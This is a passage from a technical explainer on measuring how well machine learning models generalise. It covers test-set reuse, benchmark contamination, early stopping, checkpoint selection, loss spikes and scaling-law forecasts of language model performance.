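Here R₁ is the model's expected error on the distribution behind the old test set, and R₂ is its expected error on the distribution behind the new one. The difference between the old score and R₁ includes any effect of reuse. R₁ − R₂ is the effect of any difference between the two distributions, and the remainder is due to chance in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 new images, chance could account for about one percentage point of the ImageNet drop at 95% confidence.

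Determining whether test-set reuse or a changed distribution caused the rest of the drop requires comparing many models. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning against the old images, so if reuse explained their higher accuracy, their advantage should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, the rankings barely changed and the advantage grew. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. Recht and colleagues concluded that most of the drop came from a difference between the old and new distributions.

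A further experiment showed how small that difference could be. For ImageNet, paid workers had selected, from a grid of candidate photographs, those that showed a given subject, such as a breed of dog. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool, varying only how often workers must have selected an image for it to be included.

| New ImageNet test set | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy |
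|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original selection rates | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Images that at least 70% of workers selected | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Images that workers selected most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points. The study can't rule out that reuse inflated all the scores by the same amount, because that would leave the rankings and slopes unchanged. Testing for that would require a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden for years, which neither benchmark had.

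### Reuse in Kaggle competitions

Kaggle divides its test sets this way. Contestants submit predictions for every test example. During the competition, the public leaderboard shows their accuracy on one part of the test set, while their score on the other part stays private until the end. When the division is random, both parts come from the same distribution, so a consistent gap between a model's public and private scores points to reuse of the public part.

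Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the most popular competition scored by accuracy, contestants made over 35,000 submissions against a public set of about 249,000 examples, yet the public and private scores were nearly identical. Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of about half a percentage point for that many models even if contestants had fixed them all in advance, so the result was close to the theoretical margin for a public set that isn't reused.

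Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only five had average gaps well beyond about two points in either direction. In one, the public and private sets differed systematically. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting when a test set is reused.

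They did find signs of mild overfitting. Statistically significant gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10% of submissions, though in the largest competitions these gaps were only about one percentage point. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, likewise found that public and private scores generally moved in parallel but could vary considerably.

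Reuse did so little harm for two likely reasons. Researchers may informally follow something like the Ladder rule, building only on clear improvements. The models they train are also more alike than the theory allows for, since most come from similar training methods applied to the same data. Recht and colleagues had little evidence to favour one explanation over the other.

A developer with a large, randomly chosen validation set can therefore consult it many times without making its error estimate much less reliable, as long as the tuning is ordinary. It matters more that the set resembles the data the model will be used on. ImageNet accuracy fell by 11 points or more on a new test set that researchers had tried to draw from the same distribution, and few deployed models are used on data that close to their test set. However, both studies covered classification, and most of the models had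 no opportunity to learn the test answers during training, whereas language models trained on web text often have one.

### Leakage and contaminated web text

A held-out example is useful only if the model has not trained on it or a copy of it. If a news agency's story appears on 40 websites, randomly dividing web pages will probably put copies in both the training set and the held-out set. The model's loss on the held-out copy then partly measures memory. Suppose a tenth of the questions in a test leaked into the training data and the model answers all of those correctly. If its error rate on the rest is 30%, its measured error rate is 27%, and adding more questions with the same share of leaks would not correct the underestimate.

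Benchmark questions reach the web in several forms. *Excess Separability* (2026) distinguishes exact copies, paraphrases, the documents the questions came from, and later discussions of the benchmark. Each raises scores by a different amount.

Developers usually search for shared strings of words. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team looked for any run of eight consecutive units of text that a training document shared with a benchmark item. It then scored the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones, and removed the whole document if the score reached 0.85. About two thirds of the removed documents came from four datasets. The method misses paraphrased or translated questions.

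Exact and near-exact copies of test questions seem to be rare in pretraining data. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a collection of web text for pretraining, reports a search of about 62 million documents for overlap with nine benchmarks. The search found 243 matching documents, or about one in 255,000. They contained material from 517 test questions, 322 of them from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The effect on a benchmark score depends on the share of questions that leaked, so the low share of contaminated documents is only partly reassuring.

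*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) checked 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks against samples from four collections of text. For nine of the benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched text in any sample, so memorising those items could raise a score by less than 0.3 points. But each sample contained at most a million documents, and the full collections would probably contain more matches.

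Searches for matching text also underestimate contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on texts with the same content as test questions but different wording, in proportions like those in real training data, raised scores on the duplicated questions. Scores also rose on other questions from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. Deleting the duplicated questions from the test would therefore not remove the whole advantage.

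When the training data are secret, outsiders have to test the model itself to find out whether the data included a benchmark. *Excess Separability* describes one method that uses the order of the questions. If a model consistently gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled orders, it was probably trained on the benchmark file. The method cannot detect questions that entered the training data one at a time or in paraphrase.

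### Single-pass pretraining

Pretraining can provide a held-out score without a separate dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) defines one-pass training as using each piece of data at most once. At step t, the program draws a batch that the model has never seen, computes the loss and only then updates the weights. The weights at that moment, wₜ₋₁, depend only on earlier batches. If batch t is an independent draw from the same distribution, the model is fixed with respect to it, which gives:

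E( loss of wₜ₋₁ on batch t ) = R(wₜ₋₁)

The loss on a fresh batch, measured before the model updates on it, estimates the model's expected loss without the bias that comes from fitting. During the first pass through the data, the training loss curve is therefore also a curve of held-out loss. After the update, the loss on that batch is no longer held-out loss, because the weights now depend on the batch.

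The training loss on a single batch is a noisy estimate of performance on new data. Averaging over the last few hundred steps reduces the noise but includes losses from older weights, so the average lags behind when the loss is falling. Duplicates in the training data also mean that some batches contain text the model has already seen. If a developer adds more computer code halfway through the run, the loss may change simply because code is easier or harder to predict. A separate validation set therefore remains useful even in a single pass through the data, because its text stays the same from one checkpoint to the next and the developer can divide it by source.

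The batch loss also measures performance only on the mixture of text used for training. The loss on fresh batches of web pages is a poor estimate of the model's loss on hospital notes, even if the developer averages many batches.

### What changes when data repeat

On the second pass through the data, or second epoch, the program computes the training loss on text it has already used to update the weights. That loss can keep falling because the model has memorized the text, even while its loss on new text rises.

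Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied pretraining on limited data because the computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. They used only 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, and measured the loss on separate validation text from the same source. For a model with 300 million weights, repeating the data lowered the validation loss at first but raised it after too many epochs. A model with 1.4 billion weights had a higher validation loss than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each size.

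Much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, restored steady improvement. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best settings ranged from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, validation loss fell with every increase in size and followed the curve:

validation loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of weights in billions. The constant, 3.43 nats, is the estimated limit for an arbitrarily large model trained this way on these 200 million tokens. It is higher than the entropy of the text, since other methods went below it. Averaging the logits of several separately trained 300-million-weight models gave an estimated limit of 3.34, and further tuning lowered the estimate to 3.27. These limits are extrapolated from a few models, though repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the estimates by at most 0.02.

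The tuning also showed that lowering each model's validation loss does not always improve the group. The best limit came from training each member for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model. Kim and colleagues suggest that members that overfit more may learn different features of the data, which complement one another in the average.

Repeating training data a few times usually does little harm. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) cites earlier work on language models in which a small number of epochs was almost as good as fresh data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured how the harm grows with further repetition. It fitted a curve to single-epoch runs, used it to predict the loss of longer runs as if every repeated token were new, and compared the predictions with the actual losses. Each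 additional epoch widened the gap by more than the one before, and the gap was larger for models with more weights relative to the amount of unique data. The models still learned something from repeated text, but overfitting eventually outweighed the benefit.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared fine-tuning for several passes over a small set of long worked solutions with fine-tuning for one pass over a larger set, using the same amount of computation. More passes could give better results even when new examples were available. After the first pass, training loss no longer estimates held-out loss, so a developer who trains this way needs separate validation data to tell whether another pass is helping.

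## Using loss curves to stop training and choose a checkpoint

Developers usually plot training loss and validation loss against epochs or steps on one chart. If both curves are falling, the model is still learning patterns that apply to new data. If training loss falls while validation loss rises, the model is overfitting. If both level off at a high value, more training of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the developer might try a larger model, a different learning rate or better data.

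The direction of the validation curve matters more than the gap between the two curves. Suppose training loss falls from 1.5 to 0.9 while validation loss falls from 1.8 to 1.6. The gap has grown from 0.3 to 0.7, but the model has improved on new data. Validation loss can also be lower than training loss for harmless reasons. Training programs usually report the average training loss over an epoch, including early steps when the model was worse, but measure validation loss at the end. Many also use dropout, which raises training loss by switching off random parts of the network during training.

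### Early stopping with patience

Early stopping ends a run once validation loss no longer improves, and keeps the best checkpoint rather than the last one. Because the loss fluctuates, most versions wait for a set number of epochs without improvement, called the patience. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set the best loss to infinity and a counter to zero.
2. Train for one epoch and measure the validation loss.
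3. If the loss is lower than the best so far, save the checkpoint, record the new best and reset the counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience, or the run has reached its maximum length, stop and return the saved checkpoint. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Here is an invented run with a patience of 3:

| Epoch | Validation loss | Best so far | Epochs without improvement |
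|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.69 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 3 |

Training stops after epoch 8 and returns the checkpoint from epoch 5. The loss at epoch 8 equals the best so far, but a tie doesn't count as an improvement. With a patience of 1, training would have stopped after epoch 4 and returned the slightly worse checkpoint from epoch 3. A patience of 4 would have allowed a ninth epoch, but if the loss there would have been 1.64, the developer couldn't have predicted it from the first eight values. The loss of the chosen checkpoint is a slightly optimistic estimate because the developer used the same validation set to choose it.

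Real curves can be much bumpier than this one. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, plotted the validation error of a small network on a glass-classification problem and found 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping after the first deep dip, near epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by only 1.1%.

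Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules of three kinds. Some stop when the validation error has risen too far above its lowest value so far:

rise (%) = 100 × ( current validation error / lowest so far − 1 )

In the invented run, the rise is 1.2% at epoch 4 and 1.8% at epoch 7. A threshold of 1% would have stopped training at epoch 4, while a threshold of 2% would have let it continue past epoch 8. Other rules divide the rise by a measure of how fast the training error is changing, because a network that is still learning quickly is more likely to recover. The remaining rules stop training once the error has risen at several successive checks, five epochs apart, regardless of how much it rose.

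Prechelt applied all 14 rules to 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and 12 network shapes. The slowest rules took about four times as much training as the fastest and lowered test error by about 4%. In about 60% of runs, even the fastest rules matched the best validation error that any rule found, and the slowest did so in about 80%. With the slowest rules, training also continued after the best checkpoint for about twice as long as it had taken to reach it. *Early Stopping*, Prechelt's practical guide that draws on the same runs, recommends a fast rule unless an improvement of about 4% justifies the extra time. The networks had at most 32 hidden units and the largest data set had 7,200 examples, so the 4% figure may not apply to large models.

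### When held-out error recovers

A patience rule stops training after a long stretch without improvement, on the assumption that further training won't help. In double descent and grokking, held-out error does improve again, but only after a stretch long enough to trigger most stopping rules.

Double descent is named for a test error curve that falls, rises and falls again. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described this shape as a function of model size. Test error peaked when a model was just flexible enough to fit every training example, then fell again for larger models. Later that year, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape during a single training run. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after deliberately making some labels wrong. For large networks, test error fell, rose as the network fitted the wrong labels, and fell again with further training.

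Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Furkan Yilmaz offered an explanation in 2020. Different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and each part has its own fall and rise in error. Suppose two parts contribute the following amounts to the held-out error:

| Epoch | Fast-learning part | Slow-learning part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

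If epoch 10 is the first low point, a rule with a patience of 20 epochs stops training at epoch 30, before it reaches 0.42. Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the learning rates so that the parts of the model learned at a similar pace, which removed the second descent and made early stopping work better. Other work found that well-chosen regularisation, such as weight decay, can flatten the peak.

Grokking is a more extreme delay. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small transformers on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, with part of each table held out. In one run, accuracy on the training entries was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out entries took almost a million steps to reach the same level. For most of that time, the network appeared only to have memorised its training data.

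In a 2023 paper, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined the inside of a network that learned modular addition this way. They found that it first memorised the examples, then gradually built a general method that used trigonometric identities. Held-out loss stayed high during this second phase because the memorised answers still interfered, and it fell sharply only when weight decay removed them. The general method therefore developed gradually, even though the validation curve showed a sudden improvement.

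These results don't justify continuing every run whose validation loss is rising, because the curve looks much the same whether or not a recovery follows. The best-known grokking experiments also used very many passes over tiny, error-free data sets. A developer who suspects the loss will recover can train one run far past the usual stopping point and use the result to set the patience for similar runs.

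Benchmark scores can also dip and recover when developers fine-tune language models. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some coding and science tests and was worse at following instructions. When they trained for eight epochs instead, several of these scores fell at first, then recovered and passed the original model's. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the score rose from 44.1% before fine-tuning to 63.3% at the end.

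The length of the model's answers gave some indication of its progress. Answers became much longer early in training, when scores were often at their lowest, and shortened as scores recovered. But longer training wasn't always better. With twice the learning rate, no decay and 16 epochs, scores eventually fell even in mathematics, and answers began to lengthen again. The recovery also depended on good solutions and a capable starting model. It did not extend to safety, as the fine-tuned models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

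### Ranking checkpoints and ending a run

Early stopping uses the validation score to decide both when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same score works well for both decisions. They trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger network, ResNet-50, on two image data sets. Each run used one of three losses: cross-entropy, PolyLoss or C-Loss. PolyLoss adds a term to cross-entropy that depends directly on the probability of the correct class. C-Loss limits how much any one example can contribute to the loss.

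For each run, they recorded the scores after every epoch up to a fixed maximum, which was 20,000 for the tabular data. They then compared choosing from the whole run with choosing only from the checkpoints that a patience of 20 epochs would have allowed. Their measure of the damage was:

gap = (best test score in the run − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score in the run

The results for tabular data are clearest when the goal is a high macro-F1, a classification score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The table gives the 95th percentile of the gap for networks trained with cross-entropy, so 95% of runs had a gap no larger than the value shown.

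| Score used on the validation set | Choosing from the whole run | Stopping early, then choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.335 |
| PolyLoss | 0.312 | 0.337 |
| C-Loss | 0.218 | 0.387 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.171 | 0.434 |

Macro-F1 was the best score for ranking checkpoints but the worst for deciding when to stop training, probably because, like the error rate, it doesn't reflect small improvements in the model's probabilities. The smallest data sets had about 1,000 examples, with roughly 135 left for validation, so the score could stay level for 20 epochs and end a run that was still improving.

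The results were different for images. For networks trained with cross-entropy, choosing the checkpoint by cross-entropy led to an accuracy gap of 0.183 at the 95th percentile, compared with 0.016 when choosing by C-Loss. The gap was 0.183 whether or not training stopped early, so cross-entropy must have ranked the checkpoints badly. Apicella and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few examples with extremely high losses raised the average loss while accuracy held steady or improved. C-Loss limits the effect of such examples.

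No score was best in every setting, and the study did not include transformers or language tasks. A developer can use different scores to stop training and to choose a checkpoint. If storage allows, they can set a generous patience on a smooth loss, save the checkpoints, and rank them afterwards by the measure that matters for the task. Apicella and colleagues did not test this combination but propose it for future work.

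### Choosing a checkpoint after fine-tuning

The quality of a language model's answers is usually what matters, and validation loss can be a poor guide to it. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in 2022, gave an early sign of this. During fine-tuning on human demonstrations, validation loss began to rise after one epoch, but further epochs still improved both people's ratings of the model's answers and the scores from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. OpenAI therefore trained for 16 epochs and used the reward model's scores to choose the final version.

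Validation loss in this setting measures the probability the model assigns to the exact wording of one particular demonstration, so overconfidence about wording can raise the loss even as the answers improve. But if answers improve after the loss reaches its minimum, that doesn't establish which checkpoint to keep, or whether any selection method is better than keeping the last one.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied checkpoint selection in 75 completed runs, mostly small-scale fine-tuning on mathematics. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed in accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, so choosing well seemed to offer some gain in accuracy. But choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave accuracy 0.76 points lower than using the last checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.32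 points).

Chang and colleagues also tried two methods based on generated answers. One chose the checkpoint that answered the most validation questions correctly. The other, which didn't require knowing the correct answers, chose the checkpoint that most often agreed with the most common answer across all checkpoints. The table gives the results for 60 of the mathematics runs, using just over 300 validation examples, and for 12 new runs on commonsense questions, using 1,024 examples. For the new runs, they fixed their method before training began.

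| Method | Mathematics: compared with lowest loss | Mathematics: compared with last checkpoint | Commonsense: compared with lowest loss | Commonsense: compared with last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.71 points | +0.01 points | +1.05 points | +0.09 points |
| Most agreement | +0.85 points | +0.15 points | +1.08 points | +0.12 points |

Both methods clearly beat choosing a checkpoint by validation loss. They did not clearly beat using the last checkpoint, because every confidence interval for that comparison included zero. In a further test on 12 mathematics runs with 1,024 validation questions, their advantage over validation loss was also uncertain.

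Small differences between checkpoints are hard to detect with a few hundred questions. Suppose that on 10% of the questions, one checkpoint is right and the other is wrong. With 300 questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.10/300), or 1.8 percentage points, so a true advantage of one point would often go undetected. When Chang and colleagues picked the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, its accuracy was 1.33 points higher than the last checkpoint's on those questions but only 0.05 points higher on the other half.

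*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that, among training runs with the same model, task and training method, those with lower validation loss generally produced better answers. The researchers fine-tuned two open models with about 8 billion weights on four tasks from customers of their company, Baseten. They varied the learning rate and batch size over 224 one-epoch runs and had another language model grade the answers under rules developed with the customers. The average rank correlations between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a run with lower loss always had a better grade.

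The agreement between loss and grades did not hold across model families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower losses than Qwen models of similar size but received lower grades. The agreement also failed when O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs. With 5,000 training examples, validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose. By eight epochs, it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Grades held steady or improved over the same period.

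Validation loss can therefore be useful for comparing learning rates even when it is a poor guide to how long to train. Chang and colleagues compared checkpoints from different points in the same run, where the amount of training varies, while most of the favourable evidence from O'Neill and colleagues comes from runs of equal length. The grades also need some caution because they were not independent of the training. The Baseten team had refined the training examples until they passed the same kind of evaluation later used to grade the models.

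Stopping near the lowest loss also helped preserve the models' ability to follow general instructions unrelated to their new task, which the task grades did not measure. When O'Neill and colleagues tested this ability, one model passed 73% of the tests after two epochs on customer-support data, but only 34% after eight. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, instruction-following recovered with more epochs, so the right number of epochs for one kind of data can be wrong for another. A developer who expects users to give the model unfamiliar instructions should test instruction-following separately at each candidate checkpoint.

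The learning-rate schedule also complicates the choice of checkpoint. Most fine-tuning runs gradually reduce the learning rate to near zero, which lets the weights settle. A checkpoint taken after two epochs of an eight-epoch run comes before most of that reduction, so it can be worse than the final checkpoint of a run planned for two epochs. This may be one reason earlier checkpoints rarely outperform the last one. O'Neill and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model, with its own complete schedule, for each number of epochs.

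Some checkpoints will be trained further with reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* reports many cases in which a high score after fine-tuning did not lead to a high score after reinforcement learning, and some models with better fine-tuning scores ended up substantially worse. A developer planning a further stage may need to run a short version of it from several checkpoints before choosing one.

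### Loss spikes in large runs

Engineers also watch the loss curve of a large pretraining run for loss spikes, which are sudden jumps, often within a few steps. Suppose the batch loss has averaged 2.10 over the last few hundred steps, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A batch with a loss of 2.35 is more than 12 standard deviations above the average, and an automatic check can alert the engineers. One high value may only mean that the batch contained unusual text. If the loss stays high on later batches, or the validation loss also jumps, an update has probably damaged the model.

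A learning rate that is too high is a common cause of loss spikes, because each step can overshoot and leave the weights where the next gradient is even larger. Corrupted text, faulty hardware and rounding errors can also cause spikes. Very large attention logits, the numbers that determine how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token, can cause them too.

O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models at a range of learning rates using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Every run that ended well above its lowest validation loss had used the highest rate, 0.003, and larger models were more likely to become unstable. When they held the rate at 0.003 instead of reducing it, the loss ended between 1.7 and 5.0 nats above its lowest point.

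The usual precaution against loss spikes is gradient clipping, which limits the size of a step. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit c, the program shrinks the gradient to length c without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, for example, it divides a gradient of length 8 by 8. If the loss still spikes and doesn't recover quickly, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate or skip some data.

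Google's engineers did this with PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, described in 2022. Its loss spiked about 20 times despite gradient clipping. Each time, they restarted training from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not recur. To test whether the batches alone caused the spikes, they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint and saw no spike. The spikes therefore resulted from particular batches combined with a particular state of the weights.

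By 2025, some developers were acting on warning signs before the loss spiked. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported doing this with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights that is unrelated to K2-Horizon. Moonshot trained it with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole. In a smaller trial with ordinary Muon, the attention logits had grown beyond 1,000. For the full run, Moonshot added a rule that scaled down the weights that produced a logit whenever it exceeded 100. Moonshot reported that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The logits reached the limit early in the run, then settled below it after about 30% of the training steps.

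## Predicting task performance from pretraining loss

Before committing months of computation to a large model, developers want to know what loss it will reach and what it will be able to do at that loss. They have sometimes forecast loss to within 1%, but their forecasts of individual abilities have been much less reliable because the relationship between loss and ability varies by task.

### The scaling law for loss

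A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the most widely used form in 2022, alongside a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, each used once. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find the five constants E, A, α, B and β by fitting the formula to the losses of completed runs.

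Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted it to models with between 14 million and 600 million weights:

L(N, D) = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435

For a model with 600 million weights trained on 12 billion tokens, this gives 1.35 + 0.672 + 0.685, or 2.71 nats. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so doubling either the weights or the data doubles the computation. Doubling the data would lower the predicted loss by 0.18 nats, compared with 0.12 for doubling the weights, so a developer with twice the computation should put more of it toward data. With unlimited data, a model of this size would still have a predicted loss of 2.02.

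These constants are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for E is 1.0 to 1.6, because a lower floor with slower improvement fits the same runs almost as well. The formula's typical error on the single-pass runs was about 4%, or 0.12 nats at a loss of 2.71, which is as large as the predicted benefit of doubling the model's size.

The original constants needed correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a floor of 1.69 nats and exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the paper and refitted the formula. They found that the published constants matched the points poorly, and their own fit had a floor of 1.82 nats and exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. For Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the two sets of constants predict similar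 losses of 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But the original constants imply that DeepMind should have used the same computation to train a smaller model on several times as many tokens per weight, while the corrected ones imply about 20 tokens per weight, which is what DeepMind used.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final loss from much smaller runs. It used a simpler formula in which loss depends only on the amount of computation, C:

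L(C) = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor and b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as computation grows. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with the same method but with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI reported that the forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code kept out of the training data.

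OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most one thousandth of the computation. It predicted the average logarithm of the share of attempts that succeeded, which changes more smoothly than the share itself. This forecast was accurate too, but OpenAI said that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example is Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 did well, so extending the earlier trend would have given the wrong answer.

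The forecast is good evidence that loss can be predictable over a very large range of computation, but outsiders can't repeat it because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training details.

### From computation to loss to task score

Developers often forecast a task score by predicting the loss from the planned computation, then predicting the score from the loss. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tested this two-step method on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion weights, each trained on one of three collections of text.

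Their formula for loss allows for over-training, which means training a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the computation spent. Developers do this because a smaller model is cheaper to run once people are using it. Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per weight, for example, while the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 had about 290. If M is the number of tokens per weight, then D = M × N, and the computation C is about 6 × M × N². Solving for N and D, substituting them into the scaling law and assuming that α and β are equal gives:

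L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η

The exponent η is half of α, and the constants a and b come from A and B. As computation grows, the part of the loss above E shrinks at the same rate for every fixed M. Over-training therefore changes how high the curve starts but not how steeply it falls. Gadre and colleagues found this when they trained small models with 20 to 640 tokens per weight.

They then related the loss to the average error rate on a group of tasks:

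error = ε − k × exp(−γ × loss)

The constant ε is the error rate at very high loss, and k and γ determine how quickly errors decline as loss falls. If ε is 0.9, k is 2 and γ is 0.7, the predicted error rate is 66% at a loss of 3.0 nats, 55% at 2.5 and 41% at 2.0, so each half-nat improvement removes more errors than the one before. If the true loss is 2.5 and the forecast is 0.7% too low, the error forecast is off by about 0.4 percentage points. When the loss forecast is this accurate, the accuracy of the error forecast depends mainly on how well the second formula fits the task.

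Gadre and colleagues fitted the loss formula to five small runs, the largest with 411 million weights. The formula predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion weights and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much computation as the five small ones together. The prediction was equally close for a model with 6.9 billion weights and 138 billion tokens.

For the error formula, they added a run with 1.4 billion weights. The table gives the relative error of the resulting forecasts for the 6.9-billion-weight models on four individual tests and on the average over 17.

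| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

The forecasts of the average were excellent, but many forecasts for individual tests were poor. If a model's true error rate on a test is 30%, a forecast that is 80% too high predicts 54%. Performance improves faster than the formula predicts on some tasks and more slowly on others, and these differences largely cancel in an average. A developer who is worried about a single ability, such as one covered by tests for dangerous capabilities, cannot rely on that cancellation.

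Gadre and colleagues also made prediction easier by keeping only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one model with 154 million weights had scored 10 percentage points above chance. This excluded tasks on which small models could only guess. Without the extra run, the error in the predicted average for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Forecasting a score therefore required larger and more expensive trial runs than forecasting the loss.

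The loss forecasts also became unreliable for models trained on only five tokens per weight, and they often failed to predict loss on computer code for models trained on C4's English web pages. Surprisingly, forecasts of the same models' loss on German text were reliable.

### When equal loss means equal scores

The two-step method assumes that a model's loss contains most of the information needed to predict its task performance. If so, a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly should get similar task scores whenever they have the same loss.

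Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among models they had trained on the same data, those with the same pretraining loss had roughly the same task scores, even when they differed in size. On several harder tests, including MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2 nats, and then rose.

Qin and colleagues extended the comparison to models that had reached their loss in different ways. Some had trained once on fresh text, some had repeated the same text for up to 64 epochs, and some had trained on paraphrases written by another model. Across all these models, average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and SQuAD, followed a single curve against held-out loss. For GSM8K, HumanEval and other tests that were too hard for such small models, the researchers instead measured the bits per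 byte of the correct answer and again found a single curve.

This is good evidence that neither repetition nor paraphrasing changes what a given loss means for average performance. The experiments don't establish Qin and colleagues' stronger claim that loss is a "sufficient statistic" for ability, which would mean that nothing else about a model helps to predict its scores. The models had at most 600 million weights and shared one design and one original collection of text. An average can also hide tasks that behave differently, as the results of Gadre and colleagues show. The agreement on harder tests is less surprising than it looks, because the bits per byte of a correct answer is itself a form of loss.

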